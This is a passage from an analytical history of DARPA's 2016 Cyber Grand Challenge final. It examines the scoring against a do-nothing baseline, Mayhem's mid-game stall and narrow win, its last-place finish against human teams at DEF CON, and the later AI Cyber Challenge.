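Later in 2016, fuzyll worked through DARPA's raw data to find out what a machine would have scored if it had never patched and never attacked. For each program, this imaginary machine gets 200 points a round, or 100 if any contestant successfully attacked that program on any rival's server in that round. The total, the do-nothing baseline, is 258,500 points:

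| Machine | Points | Difference from the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| Do-nothing baseline | 258,500 | 0 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 |

Mayhem scored 47% of the 568,800 points that perfect play would have earned. A team that installed no software would have scored 45%, which could have won it third place and $750,000.

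### How far to trust the baseline

fuzyll gives two caveats. One is that the analysis takes the organisers' scoring of each round on trust. Outsiders could hardly check it, because DARPA had not released the code that measured the scores, as Stortz (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, complained. The other is that some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched. They would have worked on an idle machine, so the baseline may be too high.

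Shoshitaishvili and colleagues made a stricter estimate by assuming that once a machine had launched an exploit for a program, the exploit would hit the idle machine in that round and every later one. The idle machine then scores 255,678 and still finishes third, but by only 1,226 points.

fuzyll nevertheless defends the design of the game. General hardening already existed, and in fuzyll's view DARPA wanted machines that understood a flaw well enough to prove it and write a patch for it. With no official attacks in the final, only a machine that could do both would score consistently. On this view, the high baseline shows how hard the problem was and how incomplete all seven machines were.

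The organisers had doubts about leaving the program authors' own attacks out of the final. Price and colleagues write that using them might have given teams more reason to deploy defences, and would have shown better what the machines' patches could do. The contestants proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 programs, so for most programs a good patch earned nothing.

### Where the lead came from

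fuzyll also lists each machine's score in each round, numbered from 0 to 95. The next table is a new calculation from those figures. It splits the game into four stretches and shows how far the top three machines were above or below the baseline in each. The second column gives the average number of programs, usually out of 15, that somebody successfully attacked in a round.

| Rounds | Programs attacked | Mayhem | Xandra | Mechanical Phish |
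| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–6 | 2.6 | −92 | −1,411 | −2,721 |
| 7–29 | 4.8 | +11,793 | +6,154 | +6,596 |
| 30–39 | 1.1 | +226 | −1,819 | −1,206 |
| 40–95 | 2.1 | −385 | +612 | −6,717 |

Mayhem gained its whole advantage over the baseline in 23 rounds. After round 39 it led Xandra by 9,003 points, and Xandra won back only 997 in the remaining 56 rounds.

In the final, Mayhem was one of three machines that tied as the first to prove a vulnerability in a program called CROMU_00055, according to Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*. It was the first on its own for CROMU_00097 and CROMU_00096. Soon after its first two successes, Mayhem replaced the two programs involved and a third with patched versions in a single round, probably round 4, when its score fell 358 points below the baseline. From round 7 on, with those patches in place, its score was usually 400 to 800 points above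 the baseline.

A machine can beat the baseline by attacking, which earns extra points, or by defending, which earns 100 points whenever rivals are exploiting a program but nobody exploits its copy. In round 22, Mayhem was 819 points above the baseline while six programs were under attack. Defence can account for at most 600 of those points, so at least 219 came from attacks. In most other rounds the limit is looser, and the 11,793 points can't be divided between attack and defence from the totals alone.

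### How Mayhem stopped playing

The team noticed the trouble in the network traffic that DARPA gave them during the game. Mayhem normally sent something every round, so when a round went by without any traffic from it, Nighswander knew something was wrong. Mayhem sent nothing in the next rounds either. The only other information the team had was the machine's temperature and power use, which suggested that it was still under heavy load.

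Mayhem's team asked DARPA to restart the machine. Vamosi recounts that the organisers paused the game and checked their own equipment. They found no fault in the hardware or the contest software, so DARPA's Mike Walker ruled that Mayhem had simply stopped playing and that an autonomous system had to be allowed to fail.

Officials told the team that Mayhem was submitting answers for rounds that had already ended, so the contest's servers were rejecting them. Mayhem seemed to be receiving data faster than it could process it, and its answers fell further and further behind. The cause of the slowdown is unknown. Nighswander said a disk in the main database machine may have failed, but the team had kept few logs because the contest would only happen once. Williamson suspected a fault that appears only after many hours, because Mayhem had never played a game that long.

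The five-round practice sessions were too short to expose such a fault, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues complain that problems that took many rounds to develop were very hard to find. Their team had put a lot of work into making its own system, Mechanical Phish, survive breakdowns. It kept five copies of its database on separate machines, and in tests it kept playing with up to two-thirds of its computers out of action.

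Accounts differ on when Mayhem stopped working. In *CGC Wrapup Video*, Nighswander (2017) says it began to decline around round 30, while fuzyll says it did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds. The archive lists a patch from Mayhem in round 49 and another in round 95, the final round.

The scores make it very unlikely that Mayhem installed any other patches in between. Each patch requires a round offline, which lowers the score by at least 100 points against the baseline. Mayhem was exactly 100 points short in rounds 49 and 95, but never more than 22 points short in the 45 rounds between them. It was also never above the baseline in those 45 rounds, so it probably made no successful attacks. From round 71 to round 94 it matched the baseline exactly, presumably because the last programs it had patched were no longer in play.

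The patch in round 95 is probably the one Nighswander remembers as a brief revival. He told Vamosi that Mayhem submitted something about ten rounds late, for a program that happened to still be in play. That took the program offline in the last round, when there was no time left for the patch to help.

The team thought it had lost and handed out the T-shirts it had brought. The audience was watching a replay from the beginning, so Rebert had to give cheerful interviews on stage about a lead he expected to disappear. The team realized only during the show that a silent machine still collects points and that the early lead might be enough to win.

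### Skill, restraint or luck?

Rebert attributes the win to Mayhem's large early lead and to scoring rules under which a machine that had stopped could still score well. The round-by-round scores support both reasons. From round 40 to the end, Mayhem was almost idle but scored more than every rival except Xandra.

Few attacks were succeeding by then, so Mayhem had little to lose by leaving its programs unpatched. Nighswander suggests, half jokingly, that this was partly because Mayhem, the strongest attacker in the early rounds, was broken for much of the contest. If another machine had gone idle while Mayhem kept working, that machine would have been attacked more often.

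Mayhem was lucky that it stalled when it did. If it had stopped after round 14 and matched the baseline from then on, with every other score unchanged, it would have finished with about 262,500 points and beaten Xandra by roughly 500. If it had stopped one round earlier, it would have lost by about 80 points. The actual stall came well after that, so Mayhem had a comfortable margin, but it would probably have lost first place if the same fault had occurred in the first hour.

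Mayhem's rivals also had breakdowns, and lost more points to them. Rubeus fell about 6,300 points below the baseline in rounds 26 to 29, and Mechanical Phish about 4,900 in rounds 40 to 42. Price and colleagues report that at least two teams badly slowed their own services by deploying faulty patches, which may explain these losses. Even without the losses, neither machine would have come within 10,000 points of Mayhem.

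The effect of Mayhem's restraint in patching is harder to assess. In the first seven rounds, Mayhem lost almost nothing against the baseline, while Xandra lost 1,411 points and Mechanical Phish lost 2,721, probably in part because of needless downtime. According to Communications of the ACM, the seven machines wrote 421 new pieces of security software during the final.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues' recalculations give a rough idea of what attacking and patching were worth, though only for Mechanical Phish:

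| Mechanical Phish's policy | Recalculated score |
| --- | --- |
| Never attack, never patch | 255,678 |
| Attack, never patch | 267,065 |
| Attack, patch a program only after exploiting it | 271,506 |

In this calculation, attacks add about 11,400 points and well-timed patches another 4,400. The 267,065 points are a hypothetical score for Mechanical Phish, so we can't conclude from them that patching added less than 2% to Mayhem's score. Nobody has published the same calculation for Mayhem. If Mayhem's game was similar, its exploits mattered more than its patches, and patching sparingly mainly kept it from losing points unnecessarily.

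Mayhem was probably not the best attacker over the whole game. By Nighswander's count, it exploited 11 programs, while Mechanical Phish exploited 15. But Mayhem exploited its 11 in roughly half the time, and nobody knows how many it would have exploited by the end.

The successful attacks in the final also varied little. In the discussion that Stortz joined, Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, wrote that most of the flaws found were stack overflows, the kind that can overwrite a return address. He counted only one legitimate attack on the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. In at least 5 of the 20 programs, however, the machines found flaws that the programs' authors had not intended.

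### Against human teams

The organisers of DEF CON, the hacking conference held alongside the final, invited the winner to play against fourteen human teams in their own capture-the-flag contest, which began the next day. Walker said that any result other than last place would be shocking.

Mayhem came last. Brumley gives its score as 72,047, just behind the 14th team's 73,368. The Plaid Parliament of Pwning, a Carnegie Mellon team that included Nighswander and Williamson, won with 113,555. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

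The DEF CON organisers had modelled their game on DARPA's, where an idle machine also earns points. Without knowing what an idle team would have scored at DEF CON, we can't tell how much of Mayhem's score came from finding and fixing flaws. The small gap between Mayhem and the 14th team therefore doesn't mean that Mayhem was nearly as good.

DEF CON's programs were also fewer and much harder. DARPA's final had 82, which Nighswander rated mostly easy to medium, while DEF CON had at most a dozen, all very hard. A machine that can work on many programs at once gains less from its speed when there are so few.

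Mayhem also had technical problems. DARPA's staff were afraid of leaking details of their contest software, so the DEF CON organisers had to write their own version, and they had little chance to test it with Mayhem. In Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Rebert and Nighswander describe the worst mismatch. The recorded network traffic had sender and receiver swapped, so an attack on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem. The human players noticed and swapped them back, but Mayhem could not, so Rebert spent much of a night fixing the problem by hand, which the DEF CON rules allowed. Afterwards Mayhem found a few more crashes in the traffic.

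Mayhem's best moment was an exploit that the winning team had not managed to write. One program had a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte outside a buffer. Nighswander's teammates could crash the program with it but saw no easy way to take control. George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, was still working on it when Mayhem used the same flaw against them.

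Mayhem's exploit worked in stages. The zero byte changed part of an address the program had saved, so the program later restored the wrong values for its variables. Those wrong values made it possible to exploit the same code in a second way. Tracking so many changed values is tedious for a person, but a symbolic executor does it routinely. Brumley seems to be describing the same incident when he writes that Mayhem took a fraction of a second to solve a state that was too complicated for people to follow.

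Some human teams also copied Mayhem's patches. Nighswander's team knew Mayhem well enough to be sure its patches hid no back door, and he saw other teams copying them too.

Shellphish, which built Mechanical Phish, had qualified for DEF CON as a human team and let its machine work alongside its members. The machine started its search from inputs that members had typed while exploring a program, which took it deeper into the program than it could get alone. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on human input. Shellphish finished tenth. Rebert objects that with such mixed teams, nobody can tell whether a good result is due to the people or to the machine.

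### From the contest to a product

ForAllSecure was still largely self-funded when it won. Rebert told Dark Reading, in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, that the prize money would pay for the company's operations and further research. The machine went to the Smithsonian.

According to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*, Brumley put aside Mayhem's offensive abilities because he thought defence was more important, and turned the system into a commercial tool for testing software. The US Department of Defense became a customer, with a contract in 2020. Bugcrowd has owned the company, renamed Mayhem Security, since November 2025.

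DARPA never held a second Cyber Grand Challenge. The nearest equivalent is the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and which *SoK* (2026) calls a spiritual successor. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, and the contestants could use large language models. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, the same number of finalists as in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

The task had changed a good deal. Mayhem had less than ten hours to work on small programs written for the contest, and was given only the binaries. The 2025 finalists had about 143 hours to work on 53 projects based on real open-source software in C and Java, and they had the source code. Patching source code avoids much of the difficulty of patching a binary, but real projects are far larger than DARPA's challenge programs and have all the complications that DECREE left out.

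Finding and fixing flaws remained closely linked. Andrew Carney, who managed the new challenge, told The Record in *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) that finding a vulnerability may help a machine write a patch where other ways of generating code struggle. DARPA and other agencies set aside $1.4 million for finalists that could show they had used their systems on critical infrastructure.
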